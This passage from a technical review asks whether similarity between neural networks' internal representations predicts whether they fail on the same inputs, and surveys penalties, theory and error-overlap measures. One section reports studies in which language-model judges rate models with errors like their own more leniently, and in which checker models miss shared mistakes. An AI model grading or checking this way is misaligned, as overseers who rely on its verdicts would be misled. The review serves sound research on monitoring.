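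The next reason Huh and colleagues give is scale. They assume that a single best representation exists and argue that larger models are more likely to get close to it, whatever their architecture. Their last reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks to find simple solutions among the many that fit their data. They suggest that this tendency grows with size, which would stop very large models from using their extra capacity for elaborate and unusual representations.

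They also prove convergence in an idealised world. In this world, every event has exactly one picture and one description, and a model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best representation f satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where c is a constant. The right-hand side measures how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. Those probabilities are the same for the pictures as for the descriptions, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same table of dot products. The proof depends on the one-to-one match, which real data lack. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph.

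To test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by neighbour overlap and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than weak ones. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong alignment. Later work, including *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), has disputed the trend.

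### From convergence to shared blind spots

Huh and colleagues argue that models should hallucinate less as they approach an accurate picture of reality. But they add that a larger model's biases would more accurately reflect the biases in its data. They do not conclude that converging models will fail together, but their point about bias raises that worry, because if every model converges on what the data contain, they will all share the data's gaps and errors.

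Two models can become more accurate and still fail together more often if their errors become more correlated. Suppose each model errs independently on 10% of inputs, so that both fail on 1%. Both then improve until they err on only 2%, but their error correlation rises to 0.6. The joint failure rate is now 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 1.2%, which is slightly higher than before even though each model makes a fifth as many errors.

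The example assumes that error correlation rises as representations converge, which doesn't follow from the hypothesis. The remaining errors might come from the parts of the representations that still differ. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) give some reason to suspect this in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, where they found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. The mismatch shrinks roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would. If models also make most of their mistakes on rare inputs, they are least alike where they are most likely to fail, and a similarity score computed on common inputs would overstate the risk that they fail together.

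### Training networks to differ inside

A direct test is to change the representations and see whether the errors change too. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring new ways* with ResNet-34, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network normally, then trained a second with a penalty if its activations at a chosen layer could be predicted from the first network's activations at that layer.

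The method uses two losses. A small linear predictor P takes the old network's activations z_T and tries to reproduce the new network's activations z_U. The new network minimises

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\,S(z_U, Pz_T)$$

while the predictor minimises

$$-S(z_U, Pz_T)$$

S is roughly the share of variance in the new activations that the predictor explains, averaged over the layer's channels (its groups of units), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Throughout training, the predictor is updated to find a linear relationship between the old and new activations, while the new network is updated to remove it and still classify the images correctly. Rotating or stretching the old activations would not keep the penalty low for long, because the predictor can learn the same transformation. For larger ensembles, Wald and colleagues trained each new network against all the earlier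 ones together.

Their results for four choices of layer, with κ averaged over pairs of networks, were:

| Penalised layer | κ, two networks | Accuracy of second network | Accuracy of two-network ensemble | κ, five networks | Accuracy of five-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 94.7% | 95.44% | 0.52 | 95.94% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 94.4% | 95.58% | 0.48 | 96.13% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 94.3% | 95.54% | 0.49 | 95.98% |
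| 8 | 0.45 | 94.4% | 95.57% | 0.47 | 96.10% |
| 13 | 0.44 | 94.6% | 95.75% | 0.49 | 96.03% |

This result supports the view that similar representations warn of shared failure. Wald and colleagues kept the architecture, data and training settings the same, and error consistency fell whichever layer they penalised. So something about the representations, or the pressure to change them, affected which images the networks got wrong.

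But the effect was small. At these accuracies, two ordinary networks both misclassified about 290 of the 10,000 test images. The penalty lowered that to between 250 and 270, whereas independent errors would give about 30. So at least 85% of the excess over independence remained, even though the penalty made the middle layers almost completely dissimilar. When two ordinary networks were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 76% of the time, and the penalty lowered this only to 73% or 74%. The best five-network ensemble got 19 more images right than the ordinary one. The best two-network result also looks unreliable, because an appendix table for what appears to be the same setting gives an ensemble accuracy of 95.48%, almost the same as without the penalty.

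A defender of the view can reply that the networks did not stay different. Wald and colleagues found that the dissimilarity spread to neighbouring layers, but the networks became more alike again after the next downsampling step. The readout may have received similar representations, or the new network may have kept the same information in a form that no linear predictor could recover. The argument from shared encoding would survive under either explanation, but a low similarity score at one layer would then be weak evidence that errors are independent.

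The appendix also includes runs that used linear CKA as the penalty. κ in those runs was between 0.47 and 0.51, so reducing the most popular similarity score lowered κ less than reducing linear predictability did. A third penalty, based on correlation, brought κ down to 0.02 in its most extreme setting, but only by reducing the new network's average accuracy to 37%.

### Later attempts to train for difference

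Researchers have since tried similar penalties, mostly to improve ensembles, but few report error consistency. Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, pointed out that penalising CKA directly barely pushes apart two nearly identical networks, because CKA is a cosine and hardly changes while the angle is small. They instead penalised an inverse power of the angle, which grows sharply as the angle shrinks. With five networks trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, ensemble accuracy hardly changed (62.95% to 63.10%). But the ensemble's score for telling the training classes from unfamiliar images, in this case pictures of house numbers, rose from 89.8 to 92.7, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

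*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ensembles that differ only in their final layers. A penalty on correlated activations lowered CKA and improved detection of slightly unfamiliar inputs without reducing accuracy. In both cases the benefit appeared on inputs from outside the training classes. That could help an operator who wants a warning about such inputs, but it doesn't show that the networks make fewer shared mistakes on ordinary ones.

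Yunis tried a CKA penalty on both images and text. Training ten image networks with the penalty raised the accuracy of a linear probe on their representations from 29.8% to 35.7% on a new set of images. With six small language models, none of five versions of the penalty improved the ensemble's predictions on unfamiliar text. CKA between the models' representations fell, but the training signals for predicting the next word remained highly similar across models. Yunis concludes that the models satisfied the penalty without changing their outputs much. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes that choosing language models for low CKA does little to decorrelate their errors.

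The representations may not be the problem, however, because penalising similar outputs didn't help Yunis's language models either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding small language models for disagreement more than doubled the spread of their predictions, but also made the individual models worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread. Networks trained on the same text may have few equally good ways to differ.

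In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, slightly altered the copy's weights, and trained both on the same data in the same order, without using penalties. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, pairs whose final representations were further apart, as measured by an angular version of CKA, made more accurate ensembles. Transformers fine-tuned on a similar dataset with 100 classes did not show this trend.

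### Changing the training instead

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) varied how models were made and measured how far their errors diverged. It compared a standard ResNet-50 with other models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Some differed only in their random starting weights, while others had a different architecture, training objective or dataset. The main comparison included only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in skill would not distort the results.

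They counted the images that exactly one model of a pair got right. The table gives five of their comparisons, with κ and the joint failure rate calculated from the published figures, taking the base network's accuracy as 76.2%:

| Second model | Main difference from the base network | Only one right | κ | Both wrong | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Starting weights | 8.5% | 0.77 | 19.6% | 77.3% |
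| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 0.68 | 17.8% | 78.7% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 0.65 | 17.7% | 78.4% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and dataset | 16.9% | 0.54 | 15.6% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective, dataset and readout | 23.0% | 0.37 | 12.7% | 83.4% |

CLIP and ALIGN each learned by matching images to text from their own large collections, and "zero-shot" means that ALIGN's readout was not trained on ImageNet labels. If errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 6% of images. Replacing a second ResNet-50 with ALIGN therefore removes about half of the excess shared failures, compared with at most about a seventh for the penalty used by Wald and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different datasets, but the penalty reduced κ by about the same proportion as changing the architecture did here, and by much less than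 changing the data and objective together.

Part of the gain from ALIGN comes from its readout. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also list a version of ALIGN with a readout trained on ImageNet labels. It is much more accurate, at 84.7%, but its κ with the base network is about 0.47 instead of 0.37. CLIP-L shows the same pattern, with κ rising from about 0.41 to 0.48. We would expect this from the husky example, since shared labels can align two models' errors even when their representations come from different data.

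Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also checked whether CKA could have predicted the differences. In an appendix, they compared the base network with six models at the layer that feeds the readout and found that CKA and error consistency were "not well correlated". Six comparisons are too few to settle the question, but they are evidence against using CKA to warn of shared failure.

The results of another test of the representations did track how independent the models' errors were. The test joined the units of two models, kept the least redundant ones, and counted how many a linear classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. The classifier needed 2,304 units on average for pairs that differed only in their starting weights, 1,392 for pairs with different architectures, and 512 for pairs trained on different datasets. Models with more independent errors thus seemed to contain more complementary information,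 as the argument from shared encoding predicts. But training the classifier requires labels, so the test loses the main advantage of comparing representations, which is that it needs none.

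## The case that insides and behaviour can come apart

A similarity score compares two networks' representations but leaves out the readout that turns them into outputs. Small constructed examples show that two networks can have different representations and the same outputs, or the same representation and different outputs.

### Different representations, same outputs

Model X places four inputs at (±1, ±1), and model Y places them at (±3, ±1). Y can produce the same outputs as any linear readout of X by giving the first coordinate a third of the weight that X gives it.

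The two models then make exactly the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs, both are wrong on the same 10%, whereas with independent errors both would be wrong on only 1%. Yet their linear CKA is only 0.78, and one version of RSA gives 0.56.

Stretching Y further never takes CKA below 0.71, but adding information irrelevant to the task can. Suppose inputs vary in three unrelated ways, s, u and v, each equal to +1 or −1, and only s matters for the task. One model represents an input as (s, 3u) and the other as (s, 3v). Both readouts use only the first unit, so the outputs are again identical. But most of the variance is in the second unit, which is unrelated across the two models, so linear CKA falls to 1/82, or about 0.01. Procrustes similarity is 0.10 and SVCCA is 0.50. Despite the low CKA score, combining these models would be no better than using one of them.

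### Same representation, different outputs

Now give two models, A and B, the representation of model X. Every metric reports a perfect match. A's readout answers "yes" when the first coordinate is positive, and B's when the second is, so they disagree on half the inputs. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for the first three inputs and "no" for the last:

| Input | Correct answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
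| a (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| b (1, −1) | yes | yes | **no** |
| c (−1, 1) | yes | **no** | yes |
| d (−1, −1) | no | no | no |

Models A and B are each right 75% of the time, and they are never wrong together. Independent errors would give a joint failure rate of 6.25%, so κ is negative, at −0.33. If B used the first coordinate, as A does, the joint failure rate would be 25%. A similarity score of 1 is therefore compatible with both the lowest and the highest joint failure rates possible at these accuracies.

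Neither readout makes good use of the representation, since adding the coordinates and answering "yes" unless the sum is negative would get all four right. That is why the example does not contradict a theorem in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does, and they prove that similar representations also contain the same information about any task whose answer depends only on the input. The predictions would therefore match if both readouts were perfect, but A and B have imperfect readouts, so their predictions can differ.

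The theorem also requires exact equivalence, which a CKA of 0.9 does not establish. It holds in only one direction, because two representations can work equally well for a task while keeping different irrelevant details, as (s, 3u) and (s, 3v) do.

### How much freedom a linear network has

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full extent of this freedom for a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers and no nonlinear steps:

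$$h = W_1x, \qquad \hat{y} = W_2h$$

W₁ turns the input x into a hidden representation h, and the readout W₂ turns h into the output. Training minimises the mean squared error. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the network reaches the lowest possible error whenever

$$W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx} = \Sigma_{yx}$$

where Σ_xx records how the training inputs vary together and Σ_yx how the targets vary with the inputs. The condition involves only the product W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, and the stretch from X to Y is one such Q.

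There is more freedom than this. Inputs can vary in directions that matter for the task, in directions that do not, and in directions along which the training data never vary at all. The hidden layer can carry irrelevant directions as long as the readout ignores them or cancels them out. Braun and colleagues sort the solutions into four families, each defined by what it minimises in addition to the training error. In the table, H is the matrix of hidden activations on the training inputs:

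| Family | Also minimises | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Activations and readout weights, ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed, apart from rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight norm | All weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed, apart from rotation and reflection |

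The phrase "almost arbitrary" is nearly literal, since Braun and colleagues found weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. In the last two families, the training data determine the whole table of similarities between inputs. The data therefore also determine the CKA and Procrustes scores, because both metrics ignore rotation and reflection.

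Braun and colleagues then randomly varied the weights of pairs of networks, keeping each network a solution to the task, and ran RSA at each step. Between least-squares networks, the score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Within the minimum-weight family and within the minimum-representation family, it stayed constant. But a minimum-weight network and a minimum-representation network that computed the same function did not match perfectly, because each family has its own fixed geometry.

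Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs pushes a network into one of the restricted families. Random noise in the inputs adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the product W₂W₁ and so does not constrain the hidden layer any further. Robustness to noise in the weights does, because suitably scaled weight noise adds an error that grows with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², and the networks that minimise this error are exactly the minimum-representation family.

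An error in a readout weight is multiplied by the activation it acts on, and an error in an earlier weight is multiplied by the readout weight after it, so a network tolerates these errors best when neither the activations nor the readout weights are large. If a unit has activations of size 1 and a readout weight of 1, their squares sum to 2. Tripling the activations and dividing the weight by three raises that sum to 9 + 1/9, or about 9.1. Model Y would therefore be more fragile than model X, even though their outputs are identical without noise.

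Even in the restricted families, the representation does not determine the function. Reversing the sign of every target does not change Braun and colleagues' formulas for the similarity tables, so two networks could match perfectly on RSA and give opposite outputs for every input. This cannot happen if both networks are trained on the same targets.

### From linear networks to real ones

A two-layer linear network can only multiply its input by a matrix, so these results might not carry over to networks used in practice. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until the pattern resembled two elephants, without changing the label the network gave to any training image. They also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as splitting a unit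 into two copies with half the outgoing weight each, or adding units with no outgoing weight. None of these changes increased the test error, but they made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

This result shows that nonlinear networks can also differ internally while giving the same outputs, but it does not show that training produces such differences. The theory assumes no particular learning method, and Braun and colleagues call for tests on networks used in practice. The theory also does not directly address shared failure. The networks in each family fit the training data equally well and give the same outputs on it, so the theory shows how much similarity can vary while errors stay the same. It does not estimate how often this happens among real pairs of models, whose errors differ.

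Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a class of models closer to those used in practice, including standard classifiers and GPT-style language models. In these models, each label or possible next word has its own vector, and its probability is based on the dot product of that vector with the input's final representation. If two such models of the same width give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then under a mild condition their final representations are related by an invertible linear transformation. Their CCA similarity would be perfect, though their CKA similarity might not be.

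That guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose outputs can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions), even though no linear transformation relates their representations. The construction groups inputs by label and rearranges the groups. In one model the "husky" group might lie beside "wolf" and in the other beside "teapot". If both models are almost certain that a picture shows a husky, their second choices have almost no effect on the divergence. Those second choices could matter on a hard picture, though, where a model sometimes predicts what would otherwise be its second choice.

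Nielsen and colleagues also found that networks they trained normally on CIFAR-10 had dissimilar representations despite performing similarly well, and traced this to a comparable mechanism. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the problem may be smaller in larger networks.

### Inputs that nobody compared

A similarity score can also miss differences that appear only on inputs outside the comparison set. In the linear networks, the weights for directions that never vary in the data have no effect on H. Two networks can therefore have the same representations and outputs on every comparison input and still respond differently to a new kind of input. For example, a metric computed only on daylight photographs can't detect differences in how the networks respond to photographs taken at night.

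McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give the best-known example. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the readout and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. A typical pair was therefore wrong together on at least 12.5% of the sentences, about five times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

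The copies were then tested on sentences designed to detect models that rely on shared words instead of grammar. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. The best copy would have corrected about two-thirds of the worst copy's mistakes on these pairs, whereas on ordinary sentences a second copy corrected at most about a fifth of the first one's. But the copies failed together on passive sentences. None got more than 4% right on examples such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers, so any two copies both failed on at least 92% of them.

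Unusual inputs can make two models look much more independent than ordinary inputs do, or much less. McCoy and colleagues compared outputs, not representations, so this problem affects tests of shared errors as well as similarity scores. The copies did differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports later work which found that the copies that handled shared-word sentences well and those that failed on them lie in separate basins, regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. Researchers have since used the same models to test whether similarity metrics can detect the difference.

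Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched directly for unusual inputs. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. The result is a *model metamer*, an image that differs from the original but that the network processes almost identically from that layer onwards. Metamers made from late layers often looked like noise to people. Other networks also generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, although all of these networks had learned to recognise ordinary images.

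Each network thus treats some very different images as equivalent, and many of these equivalences aren't shared by other networks. This is encouraging for anyone pairing models, because when one network labels a patch of noise "dog", another often won't. But Feather and colleagues built each metamer to match a single network, so we can learn little from their results about inputs that might mislead two networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) looked at images optimised to match several networks together. With a suitable search method, these images were recognisable even when made from late layers, which suggests that most of what several networks all ignore is unimportant detail.

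Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) qualify this in a larger study, *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They fitted a readout to each of 80 image networks, from 15 architecture families, to predict human brain responses. They then made metamers for one family at a time and tested them on the others. The average error was 0.09 within a family and 0.41 across families, on a scale where 0 means an unchanged response and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images.

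Some of that gap is expected, because each metamer was optimised for its own family. The variation among the other families is more informative, and it was highly consistent across image sets. Most of it came from general tendencies of each family, and relatively little from particular pairings. However, these readouts predicted brain activity, not labels, so the result is not direct evidence about shared mistakes.

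### Do trained networks behave like the constructions?

One objection is that nobody uses networks with elephants in their hidden layers. Training finds only some of the possible solutions, and if those are always similar, representation and behaviour could be closely linked in practice even though they are separable in principle.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove an extreme version of this for deep linear networks placed between fixed layers. Almost all the lowest-error solutions have representations that do not match, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of data, reaches ones that do. Every layer of one SGD-trained network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive differently transformed versions of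 the same inputs.

The explanation is that SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimising

$$\text{training loss} + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell\|^2$$

where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on a single example. Many solutions have the same training loss, so the second term decides between them. It penalises large activations and large gradients together, much as weight noise penalises large activations and large readout weights, and this settles the representation. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports the same effect in an experiment. Two six-layer networks trained separately on randomly transformed MNIST digits became perfectly aligned at every pair of layers, in a linear version and in a nonlinear one.

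Ziyin and Chuang also list conditions that break the alignment, including transforming one network's labels, giving each network features that the other doesn't receive, and using weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small during training. The effect of weight decay seems to contradict Braun and colleagues' account, in which minimal weights determine the representation. But the minimum-weight representation also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Two networks share it if they receive the same data in the same form, and Ziyin and Chuang's networks don't receive it that way.

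Ordinary training sometimes produces different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, reached qualitatively different solutions with identical training settings and the same outputs during training. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for another task. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), however, networks departed from the usual solutions only when training penalised similarity to earlier networks. The alternative solutions had different geometry and sometimes did better on difficult, unfamiliar versions of the task.

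The training method can also greatly change a network's internal organisation without changing its behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by turning each pixel's position into a colour. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended process of evolving images, and the other from SGD. The picture shows the output at every position, so the networks' behaviour is known to be the same everywhere, yet their hidden units are organised in radically different ways. Kumar and colleagues suspect that such differences affect how large models handle subjects on which training data are sparse, but this cannot be tested on networks that draw only one picture.

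The reply is strongest for two models trained on the same labels and used on familiar inputs. Shared labels tend to align readouts, so models like A and B, which share a representation but use different parts of it, should be uncommon. The reply is weaker for models with different training data or objectives, which an operator would choose for diversity. If training aligned all networks as closely as in Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, every pair would have a CKA of 1, and the score could not help an operator choose between them.

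## The case for measuring shared errors directly

The similarity of two networks' representations does not determine whether they make the same mistakes. An operator who wants to know whether two models fail on the same inputs could therefore compare their answers without examining their activations.

Goel and colleagues also prefer outputs for practical reasons. Anyone can compare the outputs of two models that answer the same questions, even if the models have different architectures or a company keeps their activations private. Error overlap is also easier to interpret than a CKA score, because researchers can trace it to the particular questions that both models got wrong.

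They also cite Geirhos and colleagues' argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, and infer that shared mistakes can serve as a proxy for shared mechanisms. That inference is shaky, since very different representations can produce identical outputs. But the case for comparing outputs doesn't depend on it, because an operator who pairs two models mainly wants to know whether one will catch the other's errors.

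### How κp works

Error consistency depends only on whether each model was right. Goel and colleagues proposed a measure, κp or CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), that also reflects which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. CAPA corrects for chance with the same formula as error consistency but defines observed and expected agreement differently.

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, it is the sum, over all options, of the product of the two models' probabilities. If one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and the other gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ, but the question still counts as about half an agreement.

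For expected agreement, Goel and colleagues imagine two independent models that put the same average probability on the correct answer as the real ones, p̄₁ and p̄₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has k options,

$$\text{expected agreement} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}$$

Only this part of the calculation requires labels.

Suppose two models are always certain of their answers, each gets 80% of four-option questions right, and both are wrong on 10%. Error consistency is 0.38 whatever the wrong answers are, but κp changes with them:

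| Joint failures with the same wrong answer | Observed agreement | κp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.13 |
| One-third | 73% | 0.23 |
| 60% | 76% | 0.31 |
| All | 80% | 0.42 |

In the first row, κp is above zero even though the models never give the same wrong answer. This is because κp also counts matching right answers, and the models are both right on 70% of questions, compared with the 64% expected if their errors were independent.

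κp depends on confidence as well. Two copies of a model that gives 50% to each option on every two-option question score 0, because their sampled answers would match only by luck. Two copies of a model that is always certain, and sometimes wrong, score 1. Growing confidence could therefore raise κp by itself, although Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

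Goel and colleagues took the published answers of 130 language models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its κp with the models in its group from other developers. κp rose with accuracy on both question sets. The trend also appeared within individual subjects. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

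More similar mistakes don't necessarily mean more joint failures, because better models make fewer errors. Suppose two models each err on 40% of questions with an error correlation of 0.2, and two better models each err on 10% with a correlation of 0.5. Both models err on 21% of questions in the first pair and 5.5% in the second. But when one model errs, the other also errs 52% of the time in the first pair and 55% in the second. If one model in each pair checks the other's answers, the checker in the better pair therefore misses a slightly larger share of mistakes.

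Kim and colleagues found a similar trend in how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They analysed 349 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from Helm, and used a regression to separate the effects of accuracy, developer and architecture:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, pair of average accuracy with different developers | 40% | 60% |
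| Effect of the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, the accuracy effect is about six times the developer effect. Helm also provides the more independent confirmation, because Goel and colleagues used the Hugging Face leaderboard too.

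The trend may partly reflect which wrong answers models still give as they improve. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and more accurate models may choose those more often. Two good students who each narrow a question to the same two options will share a wrong answer more often than two who guess among four, even if they studied from different books.

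In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common-sense reasoning in 12 models, failures overlapped most among the weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. These results seem to contradict the trend, but the overlap measure did not correct for accuracy. It was the number of questions that both models failed divided by the number that at least one failed. Two independent models that each fail 60% of questions score 0.43 on this measure, and two that each fail 10% score 0.05. Weak models would therefore overlap more even if all errors were independent.

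### What shared mistakes do to checking

Goel and colleagues also tested whether language models grade similar models more leniently. Without an answer key, nine language models judged 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and after controlling for the judged model's accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65 for individual judges. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

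Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own.

Pairing models from different developers, as operators often do to avoid this problem, helps only a little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers. On a mixed set of questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer's family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

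Even a lower error correlation may bring little practical benefit. Gorbett and colleagues trained linear probes to read from 15 models' activations whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims accepted by both rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in individual models' error rates outweighed the gain from diversity. An operator would therefore learn more by measuring how often a particular pair fails together than by checking who made the models.

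### Other kinds of question and larger groups

Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models, the differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. In the test of numerical estimates, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 when calculated with methods that limit the influence of extreme values.

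*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. The events themselves may account for some of this correlation. Two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance make identical errors, even if they share no information.

With three or more models, even the error correlation of every pair is not enough. Chen proves that groups with identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail at once. A small example shows why. Suppose a test has four equally common kinds of question, and models A, B and C fail in one of two patterns:

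| Kind of question | Wrong in the first pattern | Wrong in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | Only A |
| 3 | B and C | Only B |
| 4 | Nobody | Only C |

In both patterns, each model fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter, so every pairwise error correlation is zero. But all three models fail together on none of the questions in the first pattern and on a quarter of them in the second.

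Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers and found that all of them missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would miss 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few faulty answer keys could produce part of the excess.

A group that votes can also be wrong when some of its members are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

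### Predicting shared errors from unrelated answers

All these methods count errors on questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared errors from responses to open-ended prompts with no answer key. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 prompts from 38 models and compressed the responses to measure how differently the two models in each of the 703 pairs write.

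A compression program shortens a file by exploiting its regularities. If two responses have similar wording and structure, compressing them together takes much less space than compressing them separately. To get the *normalised compression distance* between two responses, Tieman and Markou join them, compress the result, subtract the smaller of the two separate compressed lengths, and divide by the larger:

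$$\text{distance} = \frac{L_{\text{joined}} - L_{\text{smaller}}}{L_{\text{larger}}}$$

Suppose two responses compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately. If they compress to 1,900 bytes together, the distance is (1,900 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.75. If the second response reuses much of the first one's phrasing and their combined compressed size is 1,300 bytes, the distance is 0.25.

This distance also depends on the responses' lengths and on which characters they contain. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every response, which keeps the length and the characters but destroys the order, and computed the distance again. For each prompt, they used a regression to predict the original distance from the shuffled one, then subtracted the prediction from the actual distance. Their score is the average of these differences over the 100 prompts. A positive score means two models' responses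 differ more in order and structure than length and characters would predict.

They then gave the same 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they took the attempts on which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected for chance using the rate at which the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided. This correction avoids a weakness of κp, which assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the options. In their data, two models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as that assumption implies.

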